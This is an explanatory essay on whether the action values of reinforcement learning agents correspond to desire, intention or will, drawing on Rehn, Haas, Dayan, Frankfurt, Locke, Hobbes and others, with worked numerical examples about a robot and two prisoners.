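# Can the action values of a reinforcement learning agent be read as its desires or intentions?

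## Background: action values in machines, and desire, intention and will in philosophy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error, guided only by a reward, a number that scores each step it takes. An "agent" here is anything that selects actions, such as a chess program or a foraging bird, and calling something an agent does not imply that it is conscious. Reinforcement learning programs have learned to play the board game Go better than any human, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals and people choose.

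Many reinforcement learning agents estimate how much reward each available action will bring in the long run. This estimate is called the action value, or Q-value, and a typical agent takes the action with the highest one. Because action values guide choice in this way, it is natural to describe them in psychological terms. Erik Rehn's *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats them as something close to an agent's will. Other writers locate desire in the reward itself or in the value of situations, and some hold that intention requires something that a table of action values cannot supply. Judging these proposals requires knowing exactly what goes into an action value and what philosophers have meant by desire, intention and will.

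### What an action value contains

The textbook chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error* uses the example of a cleaning robot that receives reward whenever it disposes of dust. Suppose this robot is in a corridor one evening with enough charge left for one job. It can sweep the corridor for an immediate reward of 4 units, or drive to a room at the far end that holds 10 units' worth of dust but is locked on half of all evenings.

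The robot's state is its situation at a given moment (where it is, how much charge it has). Sweeping and driving are its actions. After each action, the robot is in a new state and receives a reward, which may be zero. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A greedy policy always picks the action with the highest estimated value, but policies are often probabilistic. For example, a diner might go to a favourite restaurant nine times out of ten and somewhere else the tenth.

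Reward comes from outside the agent. A machine's designer writes the rule that assigns reward to specify what the machine should achieve, and the agent cannot change that rule at will. In *Reinforcement learning*, an introduction for philosophers of mind, the philosopher Julia Haas quotes the field's "reward hypothesis", according to which everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected long-run sum of this one number. The source of reward is less clear in animals. Nothing outside an animal assigns it a reward for eating an apple, so its brain must somehow turn the taste into a reward, and how it does so is in dispute.

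The sum in question usually gives less weight to later rewards. If the rewards to come are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent's objective is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 a reward two steps away counts for 81 per cent of its size. At γ = 0 nothing counts except the next reward.

The state value, V(s), is the total discounted future reward the agent expects from state s under its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the total it expects if it takes action a in s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the action value minus the state value, or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Both kinds of value differ from reward. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, illustrates the difference with coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding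 still has a high value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee.

Here, "expects" refers to a calculation and does not imply that anybody is looking forward to the reward. For example, a 50 per cent chance of ten pieces of chocolate gives an expected reward of five pieces.

The action value of any step depends on the values of the states it may lead to, and an equation ties them together. In the notation of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Value of an Optimal Policy*, with one substitution, it reads:

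Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next. For each of them, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing there after taking action a in state s. The bracket holds what landing there is worth: the reward r received on the way, plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available on arrival. (The "max" assumes an agent that will choose the best action from then on. For any other policy an average over the actions it might take replaces the maximum.)

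With γ = 0.9, the value of driving to the room from the corridor is 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 10] + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0] = 4.5. The value of sweeping is 4, so a greedy robot drives to the room. If the robot instead chose between the two by tossing a coin, the value of being in the corridor would be their average, 4.25, and driving would have an advantage of 0.25.

For the rest of this report, the most important feature of the equation is that it multiplies the probability of each outcome by its reward and adds the products into a single number. If the room held only 5 units of dust but was never locked, driving there would be worth 1 × 0.9 × 5, again 4.5. A large reward behind a door that may be locked can therefore have the same action value as a smaller reward behind an open door, and nobody could tell from 4.5 alone which case produced it. Rehn accurately describes an action value as covering both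 which outcomes the agent expects to be rewarding and how effective it believes its actions to be in reaching them. An action value multiplies these two things together, but ordinary speech keeps them apart. An agent's outcome value is how much it values an outcome, regardless of whether it can bring it about. Its efficacy belief is its estimate of how likely an action is to bring that outcome about.

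### Learning the numbers, with and without a model

The calculation above took for granted that the robot knows how often the door is locked. Usually an agent knows nothing of the kind and has to learn its values from experience. The standard method starts from any guess and corrects it by the prediction error, the gap between what the agent's estimate led it to expect and what the next step suggests:

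error = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The agent then moves its old estimate a small fraction of the way towards the new one. That fraction is the learning rate.

An agent that learns like this can update its values before the final outcome, which is why the approach is called temporal-difference learning. Haas explains it with a weather forecaster who on Monday gives a 90 per cent chance of rain for Saturday and on Tuesday gives 60 per cent. She can lower her Monday forecasts at once, without waiting for Saturday, because Tuesday's forecast rests on more information. The robot can learn from the locked door in the same way. It has not yet missed any dust, since it would have collected none before entering the room, but the best it can now expect is 0 where it had expected 4.5, so the error is −4.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of driving to the room falls to 4.05. A second locked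 door the next evening lowers it to about 3.65, which is less than the 4 units for sweeping, so a greedy robot then stays in the corridor. It would stay there even if nobody ever locked the door again, because it no longer collects the evidence that would correct the value. Designers therefore make their agents explore, which means occasionally taking an action that looks inferior.

The only change in the robot is that one stored number has fallen from 4.5 to 3.65, and the robot has no record of why. An onlooker might say that it has come to think the door is usually locked. But a run of evenings with the door open and hardly any dust in the room could have lowered the number just as much, and the onlooker would then explain the change by the dust.

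In the mid-1990s, researchers found that the firing of neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine in the mammalian brain closely follows the error term of temporal-difference learning. This discovery is a large part of why philosophers of mind take these algorithms seriously as an account of creatures like us. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still finds the evidence for such a teaching signal strong, but adds that dopamine carries information beyond reward and prediction errors, and that human learning also draws on working memory and other processes.

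The robot so far is model-free, meaning that it chooses by stored values that summarise the past. A model-based agent chooses by predicting what each action would lead to. Its model of its surroundings stores the probabilities p and the rewards r separately, and it calculates action values from them when needed. Suppose the building's owner removes the lock. A model-free robot keeps its value of 3.65 until it has driven to the room a few more times. A model-based robot that receives the news sets the probability of an open door to 1 and recalculates the value as 9 without having moved. Looking further ahead takes more work, as when a chess player runs through three moves and the replies to each, but the principle is the same. The encyclopedia's example is a diner who knows that one restaurant requires a two-dollar bus ride and charges thirty dollars for a meal rated eight out of ten, while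 the one next door charges fifty dollars for a meal rated ten. She can choose sensibly from that information without any record of past visits.

Psychologists often match model-free choice with habit and model-based choice with goal-directed action. This match is useful but rough, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites growing evidence that it does not separate the underlying processes well. Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* attributes a minimal form of agency to artificial reinforcement learners in general, and something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons" to those that search forward through a model. This is understandable, since the model-based robot has separate entries for the door and the dust, and changing either one changes its behaviour appropriately. But once the search is over, this robot too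 compares one number per action, so its efficacy beliefs and outcome values are separate only before they are multiplied together.

(Some algorithms do without values altogether and adjust the policy directly. An agent of that sort has nothing one could read as an action value, though it may behave just like one that has.)

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The most influential philosophical account of action also has two ingredients. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anybody to act. Reason can show how to reach an end, but a passion has to supply the end. Donald Davidson gave the idea its modern form in the 1960s. He held that a person's reason for acting is a pair, made up of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The pair both explains the action and causes it. For example, a woman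 goes to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes that there is tea in the kitchen. Neither the want nor the belief would be enough on its own to make her go.

Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, points out that this account defines desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action, and says nothing about how desire feels. On that definition, a robot's lack of feelings doesn't settle whether it has desires. The value equation looks like a numerical version of the belief-desire account, with p in place of belief and r in place of desire. But Hume and Davidson keep belief and desire as two separate states that produce action together, while the equation combines p and r into a product. The closest philosophical counterpart to that product is what decision theorists call expected utility, the worth of an option after accounting for the probabilities of its outcomes, which is neither a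 belief nor a desire.

Philosophers commonly distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit, and the usual illustration goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man walks round a shop with a list, putting what is on it into his basket, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists may end up identical. But if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should correct it. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they should be changed to match the world, whereas desires are like the shopper's because the world has to change to match them.

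An action value has features of both lists. It is a forecast of reward, and the agent revises it when the reward fails to arrive, as one should revise a belief. Yet it also guides what the agent does, which is supposed to be the role of desire. A follower of Hume can reply that the action value is simply a belief about future reward, and that the desire lies in whatever makes the agent act on the highest forecast. This reply has some force, because the table of values doesn't produce action on its own. If the same table were connected to a rule that picks the lowest number, the robot would avoid dust as reliably as it used to seek it. But it is hard to find a separate desire in a machine whose rule of choice is "take the largest". The reward itself seems to work like the shopper's list, since prediction errors never correct it and the agent instead changes its conduct until more reward comes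 in. But on the standard picture reward reaches the agent from outside, and it would be odd for an agent's desires to be part of its surroundings.

Philosophers also disagree about what a desire is. According to action-based theories, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire calls this the most widely held view. On this view, Nora's desire for tea consists in her disposition to get herself some, and her warm thoughts about tea are a side effect. According to pleasure-based theories, to desire something is to be prone to pleasure at having or imagining it and to displeasure at missing it. On goodness-based theories, it is to see the thing as good in some way, or as something one has reason to pursue. On attention-based theories, it is for one's thoughts to keep turning to the thing and to the reasons in its favour.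 On learning-based theories, it is to treat the thing as a reward, in the sense in which reward drives learning, and Haas defends a variant in which expected value counts as well.

Which part of a reinforcement learning agent looks like its desire depends largely on which family of theories one favours. An action-based theorist will tend to choose whatever steers behaviour, and a learning-based theorist will tend to choose the reward. The families also differ over desires that no action can serve. A football supporter who hasn't heard last night's result wants her team to have won, though she can do nothing about it. Haas lists desires about the past among the unresolved difficulties for action-based theories. Defenders of these theories usually answer that the disposition to act is conditional, so the supporter would act if she thought that some action could make the difference. A desire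 for something the agent does not think it can bring about is a wish, and an account of desire has to include wishes.

### Intention and will

A person can want to do something without intending to do it. She can rationally want to spend Saturday at the coast and also want to spend it at home, but it would be irrational to intend both. To intend to do something is to have settled on doing it, so she normally stops deliberating about whether to do it and makes further plans around it.

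Intention comes in three forms: a person can intend to paint the fence on Sunday, buy paint with the intention of painting it, and then paint it intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* describes the field's main task as finding what these forms have in common. It reports a deep split between philosophers who take intention to be a mental state that explains intentional action and those who don't. According to the entry, philosophers in the first group agree that an intention motivates, as a desire does. Most also think it requires a belief, but they differ over which, with the usual candidates being that one will do the thing or at least that one can. For example, a man who thinks the last train has gone can wish to catch it but can hardly intend to.

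The dispute that matters most for machines is whether a suitable belief and a suitable desire together make an intention. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) argues that they do. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman treats intentions as distinctive states of mind that form part of the plans people use to coordinate their lives, and that no set of desires and beliefs can replace. If Sinhababu is right, an agent with beliefs and desires may have all it needs for intentions too. If Bratman is right, the robot in the corridor could have perfect action values and still intend nothing, because it chooses each action afresh.

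Philosophers have used "will" for several things. For John Locke, the will was the mind's power to direct the body's actions, and a volition was an exercise of that power, a mental act that comes before, say, the movement of an arm. Gilbert Ryle attacked this idea of volitions in 1949. If an act is voluntary only because a volition produced it, he asked, is the volition itself voluntary? If it is, it needs another volition behind it, and so on without end. If it isn't, it is hard to see how it could make the act voluntary. Thomas Hobbes had avoided this problem three centuries earlier by treating the will as a kind of desire. He described deliberation as a succession of appetites and aversions, and the will as the last of these before the action. Harry Frankfurt similarly uses "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act. He also asked whether the person identifies with that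 desire, a question central to later work on human agency, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action. An addict who hates his craving but gives in to it acts on his own will in the sense that the craving moves him, while wishing that his will were different.

For both Hobbes and Frankfurt, the will, or volition, is whatever moves an agent to the action it takes, as distinct from everything it wants. This is the sense that matters for reinforcement learning. Rehn's case for calling action values the will relies on something like it, since in his model the agent always takes the action with the highest value, and that value already accounts for the chances of success. But an agent has an action value for every option, including those it rejects, whereas Hobbes's last appetite belongs only to the action that follows. This leaves open whether action values can count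 as the will.

The equation and the mind as philosophers describe it both have several parts, and it is unclear which parts of the agent, if any, correspond to desire, belief and intention. Reward, state value and action value all have some claim to be the agent's desire. The transition probabilities look like beliefs, at least in agents that store them, and the policy or a stored plan might correspond to intention.

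The hardest cases arise because action values weight each outcome's value by its probability. If an agent gives an outcome enormous value but thinks it has no chance of reaching it, the outcome adds nothing to the value of any action, just as if the agent did not care about it. A person in that position may still want the outcome more than anything else. This leaves open whether an agent desires something it values but thinks is out of reach.

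## A prisoner who wants to escape: action values as the will

Rehn mainly tries to explain why people believe they have free will. He argues that anyone who learns from delayed rewards must imagine having acted otherwise to work out which past actions led to the reward. Earlier, in a single paragraph, he claims that action values are "something close to the 'will'" of an agent, since the agent always selects the action with the highest value. His example is a prisoner who may really want to escape but gives escaping a rather low action value because he sees that he would almost certainly fail. On this proposal, the prisoner's will depends on both how much he wants to escape and how likely he thinks he is to succeed.

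This separates wanting from willing, since the prisoner wants to be outside but wills to stay where he is. Rehn doesn't present this as a distinction, and he blurs it when he says that action values represent what an agent wants to do, because the prisoner wants to escape while his action values favor staying. That statement is consistent with the example if "wants to do" means "is inclined to do, all things considered". The prisoner's longing for freedom is then an outcome value, not an action value.

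### Two prisoners with the same action value

Some invented figures make the difference plain. Suppose that a prisoner called Ivan values freedom at 100 and recapture, with the longer sentence that follows, at −10. Another night in his cell is worth 0. He puts his chance of getting away at 1 per cent, so the action value of escaping is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−10) = −8.9

and he stays. Carl, in the next cell, dreads recapture as much as Ivan does, but he finds prison life tolerable and values freedom at only 10. He works in the laundry, knows when the vans come, and puts his chance at 5.5 per cent. For him escaping is worth 0.055 × 10 + 0.945 × (−10), which is also −8.9. Ivan values freedom ten times as much as Carl does, and the value of escaping doesn't show it, just as 4.5 didn't show how much dust was in the robot's room.

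One night a guard forgets to lock the yard, and both men now estimate their chance of success at 60 per cent. Escaping becomes worth 56 to Ivan and 2 to Carl. Both try to escape, though it would take very little to keep Carl in. The unlocked door has raised Ivan's action value by almost 65 units, but neither man wants freedom any more than he did the night before.

Knowing the odds each man gives himself is not enough to work back from the action value to the desire. A prisoner with Ivan's original 1 per cent chance could value freedom at 10 and recapture at about −9.1, and escaping would again be worth −8.9 to him. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved the general result that moving reward from one possible outcome of an action to another changes no action value as long as the probability-weighted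 average stays the same. They also showed that someone who has a complete table of action values and knows how the agent's surroundings work can determine everything about the reward except how it is distributed across each action's possible outcomes.

The ambiguity disappears if reward depends only on the agent's state and action, not on where the action leads. The worth of Ivan's freedom would then consist of the rewards of life outside, which would be reflected in the values of the actions open to him there. So we may be able to infer how much he wants to be free from the whole table of action values together with the odds, but not from the value of escaping alone.

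None of this counts against Rehn's view, which identifies action values with the will, not with desire. On the night the yard is locked, Ivan and Carl decide on the same course of action for different reasons, and it seems right to say that they will the same thing even though they want different things.

### How free a will is

Rehn then proposes a measure of how free a will is. He first turns the action values into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax, which gives each action a share that grows exponentially with its value:

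P(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(a′)

The sum runs over all the actions available. He then takes the entropy of these probabilities, which is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H = −Σ P(a) × log₂ P(a)

With two actions, H is 1 bit when their values are equal and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. Rehn calls this quantity value freedom. Even an agent that always takes the best action, rather than choosing at random, has a value freedom, and H then describes how close the action values were.

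Two scenes illustrate Rehn's idea. In one, you are sitting on a green lawn when someone asks you in a friendly way to raise your left arm if you like, and there are no consequences either way. Both options are worth about 0, so you have the full bit of value freedom. In the other, you are standing on the edge of a cliff and someone threatens to push you off unless you raise your arm. Refusing has an enormous negative value. If you are therefore 99 per cent likely to comply, your value freedom is below 0.1 bit. On Rehn's view, the laws of nature govern your arm equally in both scenes, and the scenes feel different only because you value the options differently.

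The measure also gives some unexpected results. A person who must choose between plague and cholera has high value freedom, since the two are about equally bad. Rehn accepts this and suggests that we call such a person unfree because we imagine a third option without disease. He also considers a diner who skims a menu without any preference, settles on meatballs, and is then annoyed when the waiter recommends the herring. The diner feels free although he now clearly prefers one dish. Rehn answers that the choice still matters little, and that the diner remembers having been nearly indifferent when he sat down. He therefore adds three further influences on our judgements of freedom: how free the agent was in the situations leading up to the choice, how good the agent's value estimates are (a drunk may have as much value freedom as a sober person), and whether the agent sees the options' outcomes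 as different.

Ivan's case is harder for the measure. With a 1 per cent chance of escape, he has about 0.002 bits of value freedom. If his chance were 1 in 11, escaping and staying would both be worth 0 and he would have the full bit. When the guard leaves the yard unlocked and his chance rises to 60 per cent, his value freedom drops to far less than a billionth of a bit. Most people would say that an unlocked yard makes a prisoner freer. Rehn answers that a large reward can restrict freedom just as a threat does. He thinks a man who has starved for a week has very little freedom when choosing between meatballs and no dinner, and Ivan is in the same position in the unlocked yard. He is partly right, since Ivan can hardly bring himself to stay. But when people call someone free, they often mean that nothing stands in his way, and value freedom measures only how close he is to not caring which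 option he takes. Rehn suggests testing the measure by asking people how free various simple choices are and seeing whether their answers follow how even the values are.

### Does a larger value mean a stronger will?

Rehn sums up his proposal by saying that the evenness of the action values corresponds to how free the will is, and that their "amplitudes", or sizes, correspond to the will itself, because they represent how beneficial each action appears to the agent. A well-known result about reward shows that a larger value cannot, without qualification, mean a stronger will to take the action, though that is a natural reading of the proposal.

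The result comes from reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to help an agent learn faster. Careless shaping can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a set of lecture slides, describes an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. To see why, suppose that every step earns −1 and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that doesn't discount the future can earn more by going back and forth for ever than by reaching the goal.

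Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. An agent that moves to a state with a higher potential gains a bonus, and it pays the bonus back if it returns, so circling earns nothing extra. Along any path the potential of each state in between enters once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out. Only the potential of the starting state is left over (the designer sets the potential of final states to 0). It follows, as Klassen also derives from the value equation, that

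new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state gains or loses the same amount, so whichever action was best before is still the best.

Suppose that on the night when the yard is locked, Ivan's cell has a potential of −50 and his night ends once he has escaped, failed or stayed put. Each outcome then brings a bonus of 50, so freedom is worth 150, recapture 40 and a quiet night 50. The value of escaping rises from −8.9 to 41.1 and the value of staying from 0 to 50. Ivan behaves exactly as before, but if size measured strength, he would have gone from being against escaping to having a powerful will to escape and an even stronger will to stay. Comparing sizes across situations doesn't measure strength either, because a designer can choose a different potential for every state. An action value of 60 for breakfast and 41 for escape therefore doesn't show that Ivan wills his breakfast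 more strongly than his escape.

The shaping leaves the gap between the two options unchanged at 8.9. The advantage, which is the action value minus the state value, is therefore a better candidate for strength of will than the action value itself. If the designer uses the best achievable state value as the potential, the new action values equal the advantages.

Dividing all rewards by ten doesn't change what an agent does if it always takes the best action, because the order of the values stays the same. Ivan now values escaping at −0.89 and staying at 0, so he still stays. But his value freedom rises from about 0.002 to 0.87 bits, so a change of units takes him from almost no freedom to nearly as much as the person on the lawn. Rehn says in a footnote that he is ignoring the softmax function's sensitivity to scale, and that the exact method of turning values into probabilities isn't important.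 For an agent that always takes the best action, however, the scale matters a good deal, because the choice of units determines whether Ivan counts as free or unfree.

Mathematical results show quite precisely what an agent's behavior can reveal about its values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the result that adding the same constant to every value is the only change that leaves the softmax probabilities the same. Skalse and colleagues also found that shaping the reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which policies are best for a task. If an agent chooses at random with softmax probabilities, shaping still leaves its policy the same, but multiplication changes it. So the absolute sizes of the values do not affect either agent's behavior. The order of the values affects an agent that always takes the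 best action, while both the order and the differences between values affect an agent that sometimes takes a worse one.

Agents that are still learning are an exception. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that shaping does not change the best policy but may help learning a lot or hardly at all, depending on the action values the agent starts with. Suppose Ivan starts with an estimate of 0 for every action and tries staying first. If staying earns 50, it looks far better than escaping, which he has never tried, so he has no reason to experiment. If every outcome were worth 50 less than in the original example, staying would disappoint him and he would try escaping next. The size of the values affects what he does only because he compares them with his starting estimates, so the effect still depends on a difference.

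Rehn can accept all of this with small changes to his account. He writes elsewhere in the paper that it only requires agents to select actions by their "expected relative benefit", and shaping preserves relative benefit. He should therefore measure the strength of a will by how far an action's value exceeds that of the alternatives. Value freedom also needs a fixed unit for each agent. If an agent's choices are somewhat random, the degree of randomness can serve as the unit. Otherwise, the unit could be the largest gap the agent ever faces. (Dividing each pair of values by the gap between them would not work, because every unequal pair would then have the same gap, and the threat on the cliff would restrict freedom no more than a slight preference for meatballs.) With such a unit, one can say that the same person is freer on the lawn than on the cliff, but one cannot say whether Ivan is freer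 than Carl without a way to compare their units.

### Hobbes's will and Locke's

Rehn gives no history for his definition, but it combines parts of two older, conflicting ones. The traditional definition took the will to be rational appetite. Hobbes rejected this in *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that nobody could then act voluntarily against reason. He took the will to be the last appetite before the action, however foolish that appetite may be.

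Locke thought that this confused will with desire, which can conflict. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he imagines that someone he cannot refuse asks him to persuade another man of something. He wills the speech and makes it, but desires that it fail, so will and desire cannot be the same. He added that we can will only our own actions, and only those we believe are in our power, whereas we can desire anything.

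Action values handle Locke's example easily. Suppose that offending the man who made the request has a value of −20 for Locke, that a successful speech has a value of −10, and that the speech has a 30 per cent chance of success. Speaking is then worth −3 and refusing is worth −20, so he speaks, even though the outcome he is arguing for has a negative value for him. A defender of Hobbes would correctly say that Locke also desires not to give offence and that this desire has prevailed. But that desire is about offence while the will is about making a speech, and action values preserve the difference because they attach to actions. Rehn's account of the will therefore combines Locke's view that its object is one's own actions with Hobbes's view that it is whatever prevails at the end of deliberation.

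Locke later noticed a difficulty that matters more for Rehn. In the first edition of the *Essay*, he had said that the greater apparent good determines the will, which is close to saying that people take the action with the highest value. He withdrew this in the second edition. A drunkard may see that drink is ruining his health and his estate, and may resolve to stop, but habitual thirst still drives him back to the tavern. Locke concluded that the most pressing uneasiness moves the will, and that we may acknowledge a greater good without acting on it. If the drunkard rates staying at home above going to the tavern and goes anyway, his action values do not determine what he does.

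### Pigeons that peck away their dinner

Animal experiments give a clearer example than the drunkard. If a small key lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons soon approach and peck the key, although the food comes whether they peck or not. Psychologists call this response Pavlovian, because the expectation of food alone brings it on. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams changed the arrangement so that a peck at the lit key cancelled the food. The pigeons pecked less, but they kept pecking and lost food as a result.

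Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, built a model of this experiment. The bird can hold back, which earns a reward of 1, or peck, which earns 0. It learns the value of both actions correctly, and it also learns the state value v, the average reward it gets when the key lights up. If only the action values counted, the bird would hold back over 95 per cent of the time at the settings used. The model then adds a push towards pecking that is equal to v. A weight ω between 0 and 1 determines how much this push counts, and the advantages of the two actions count for the rest:

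- holding back: (1 − ω) × (1 − v)
- pecking: (1 − ω) × (0 − v) + ω × v

The bird chooses between these two totals by a softmax. It nearly always holds back when ω is 0.2, exactly half the time when ω is two thirds, and about 40 per cent of the time when ω is 0.8. In all three cases it has learned that holding back is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0.

In this model, unlike in Ivan's case, the size of the values affects behaviour. Dayan and colleagues note that the state value makes no difference to a choice based on advantages alone, because it is subtracted from the value of every action. The push towards pecking, however, grows with the state value. By their formula, if the experimenter gave the bird one extra unit of reward on every trial whatever it did, the gap between the actions would stay at 1, but a bird with ω at 0.8 would hold back only about 4 per cent of the time. A higher state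 value therefore makes the bird less likely to do what is best for it.

Other animals get into similar trouble. Dogs that see food on the far side of a fence will run around the fence if they start at a distance, but if they start close to the food, they run straight at it and get stuck. Chicks failed to learn to run away from food when that was the only way to reach it. Dayan and colleagues suggest that some human lapses, such as a detour to a bakery on the way to work, have the same source. They stress that the animal need not have two competing goals. Their pigeon is after the same food whether it pecks or holds back, but its Pavlovian system can pursue it with only a few rigid responses, mostly approach and withdrawal.

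Rehn considers whether you could deliberately do something stupid that has a very low action value. He answers that if you go ahead, thinking about it must have skewed your estimates until the thing seemed worth doing. He could likewise say that when the pigeon pecks, pecking has the highest value at that moment. We can make this true by counting the Pavlovian push as part of the value. But an action value is a forecast of reward, and nothing in the model suggests that the pigeon forecasts any reward from pecking. If the value is simply whatever produces the action, the claim that agents always choose the action with the highest value is true only by definition.

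Rehn has a better reply. He grants that the human brain mixes many kinds of algorithms, so he could say that the action values are the pigeon's will and that it pecks against its will, much as I may sneeze against mine. This fits how people talk about compulsion and keeps the meaning of "action value" intact. But he would have to give up his stated reason for calling action values the will, which was that an agent selects the action with the highest action value in every situation. Action values would instead be what moves the agent when nothing else interferes.

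Dayan and colleagues use "the will" in yet another sense, which they take from the psychiatrist George Ainslie. They mean the faculty that protects long-term preferences from short-term temptation, which in the model would work by lowering ω. In this sense no action value could be the will, because the will determines how much weight the action values get.

### Self-control in a mind with several systems

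People, unlike the pigeon, seem able to hold back from something they very much want. Philosophers have found this puzzling because a person who does anything intentionally seems to do what she most strongly desires at that moment, so it is unclear how she could resist her strongest desire. Haas reviews attempts to explain this in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, where "synchronic" means that the desire and the resistance occur at the same time. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith suggest that certain thoughts come to a well-disposed person, such as that the cookies in front of her are unappealing lumps of fat, and that these thoughts activate her weaker desire without any action on her part. Alfred Mele's example is a man watching television who orders himself to get up and paint the shed. His desire to stay on the sofa is stronger than his desire to paint, but giving himself an order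 is easy, and he habitually obeys his own orders. Chandra Sripada divides the mind into a deliberative and an emotional system and holds that the deliberative system can block a desire of the emotional one while that desire remains the stronger.

Haas thinks that all three are wrong and that nobody can resist her strongest desire. She draws on the same research as Dayan and colleagues, and distinguishes three systems: a hardwired one, which produces responses like the pigeon's peck, a habitual one, which uses stored values, and a deliberative one, which looks ahead. Each system begins to evaluate the options and estimates how accurate its evaluation is likely to be. The system with the highest estimated accuracy then takes over, and the others shut down. Suppose that Ivan has spent twenty years in his cell and has heard about the unlocked yard. At lock-up time his habitual system rates going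 to his bunk highest, while his deliberative system rates escaping at 56. If the habitual system wins because the situation is so familiar, he goes to his bunk. According to Haas, he has not resisted his strongest desire, because the deliberative system's evaluation had shut down by the time he moved. A person can still control a very strong desire, and she does so best if she understands how the systems compete and arranges matters so that the right one wins.

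This helps Rehn, because it means that people do act on the highest action value in the system that is in charge. But the argument works only if the losing systems have no influence. In the pigeon model, the Pavlovian push and the advantages are added together, so both affect every choice. Haas herself cites rival accounts of how the systems settle their competition. Counting a desire as no longer the strongest because it has lost also seems too easy. Sripada could object that by the strongest desire he meant the one that was strongest before the contest, and Ivan does act against that one. Even if Haas is right, the values alone don't determine what Ivan does. He goes to his bunk because one system looked more accurate than another, and his highest action value, the 56, belonged to the system that lost.

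### Wanting a different will

Harry Frankfurt would object differently. In a 1971 paper, he distinguished desires to do things from desires about one's own desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but not want the craving to move him to take it. Someone who wants a certain desire to move him to act, and so to be his will, has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Frankfurt thought that having such volitions is essential to being a person. He called a creature without them a wanton, and counted animals and small children as examples.

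Three addicts take the same drug and have equally strong cravings. The first hates his craving and wants not to act on it. The second is glad of his and would renew it if it faded. The third is a wanton, who has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. When they choose, all three may put the same high value on taking the drug and the same low value on abstaining, so they would also have the same value freedom. For Frankfurt, they still differ in the way that matters most. Only the first acts on a will he does not want, and the second may be fully responsible for what he does, even though he could not have stopped.

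Rehn could reply that the difference will show in other action values. The unwilling addict gives a high value to handing his money to a friend on payday or checking into a clinic. The willing addict and the wanton give these actions a low value, unless the actions serve some other desire. This fits the kind of agent Rehn describes. It models its own conduct in order to learn from it, so it can also predict what it will do when the craving comes and prefer futures in which it does something else. The reply is good because much of what we know about people's attitudes to their own desires comes from the precautions they take. But it works only if some precaution is available. An addict who believes that no friend, clinic or resolution could make any difference gives all of them a low value, just as the wanton does. He may still want, more than anything, not to be moved by the drug, but that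 desire would be a wish that his action values don't reflect.

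## Immortality and an absent food truck: wanting what no action can bring

Aristotle distinguishes wishing from choosing in *The Nicomachean Ethics* with two examples. A person can wish for immortality, but would sound silly claiming to have chosen it. A spectator can wish for a certain athlete to win, which is possible, but she can't choose it because she has no control over the result. We choose only what we think our own efforts could bring about. We wish mostly for goals, such as health, and choose the steps that lead to them. A person who deliberates works back from the goal until she reaches something she can do herself, so Aristotle describes choice as deliberate desire for things in our own power.

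Outcome values and action values differ in much the same way. An agent can give an outcome value to the athlete's victory, but it has action values only for things it can do itself.

William James drew the same line in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). When we desire something and sense that we can't attain it, we merely wish for it. When we believe that we can attain it, we will it, even if we are wrong. James cites a boy who had lost almost all feeling in his body. When someone held his fingers still, the boy kept thinking that he was opening and closing his hand. On James's account, the boy willed an impossible movement because he didn't know that it was impossible.

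Later in the chapter James seems to drop the belief condition. He writes that he can will a distant table to slide across the floor towards him, and that this is as genuine an act of will as willing to write, although the table doesn't move. For him, willing is complete once an idea dominates the mind, and whether anything then moves is a question for physiology. In a footnote he admits that many people say they cannot will such a thing, and that he can do so only by putting the impossibility out of his mind. The footnote partly reconciles the two passages, since the impossibility doesn't hold him back while he isn't thinking about it.

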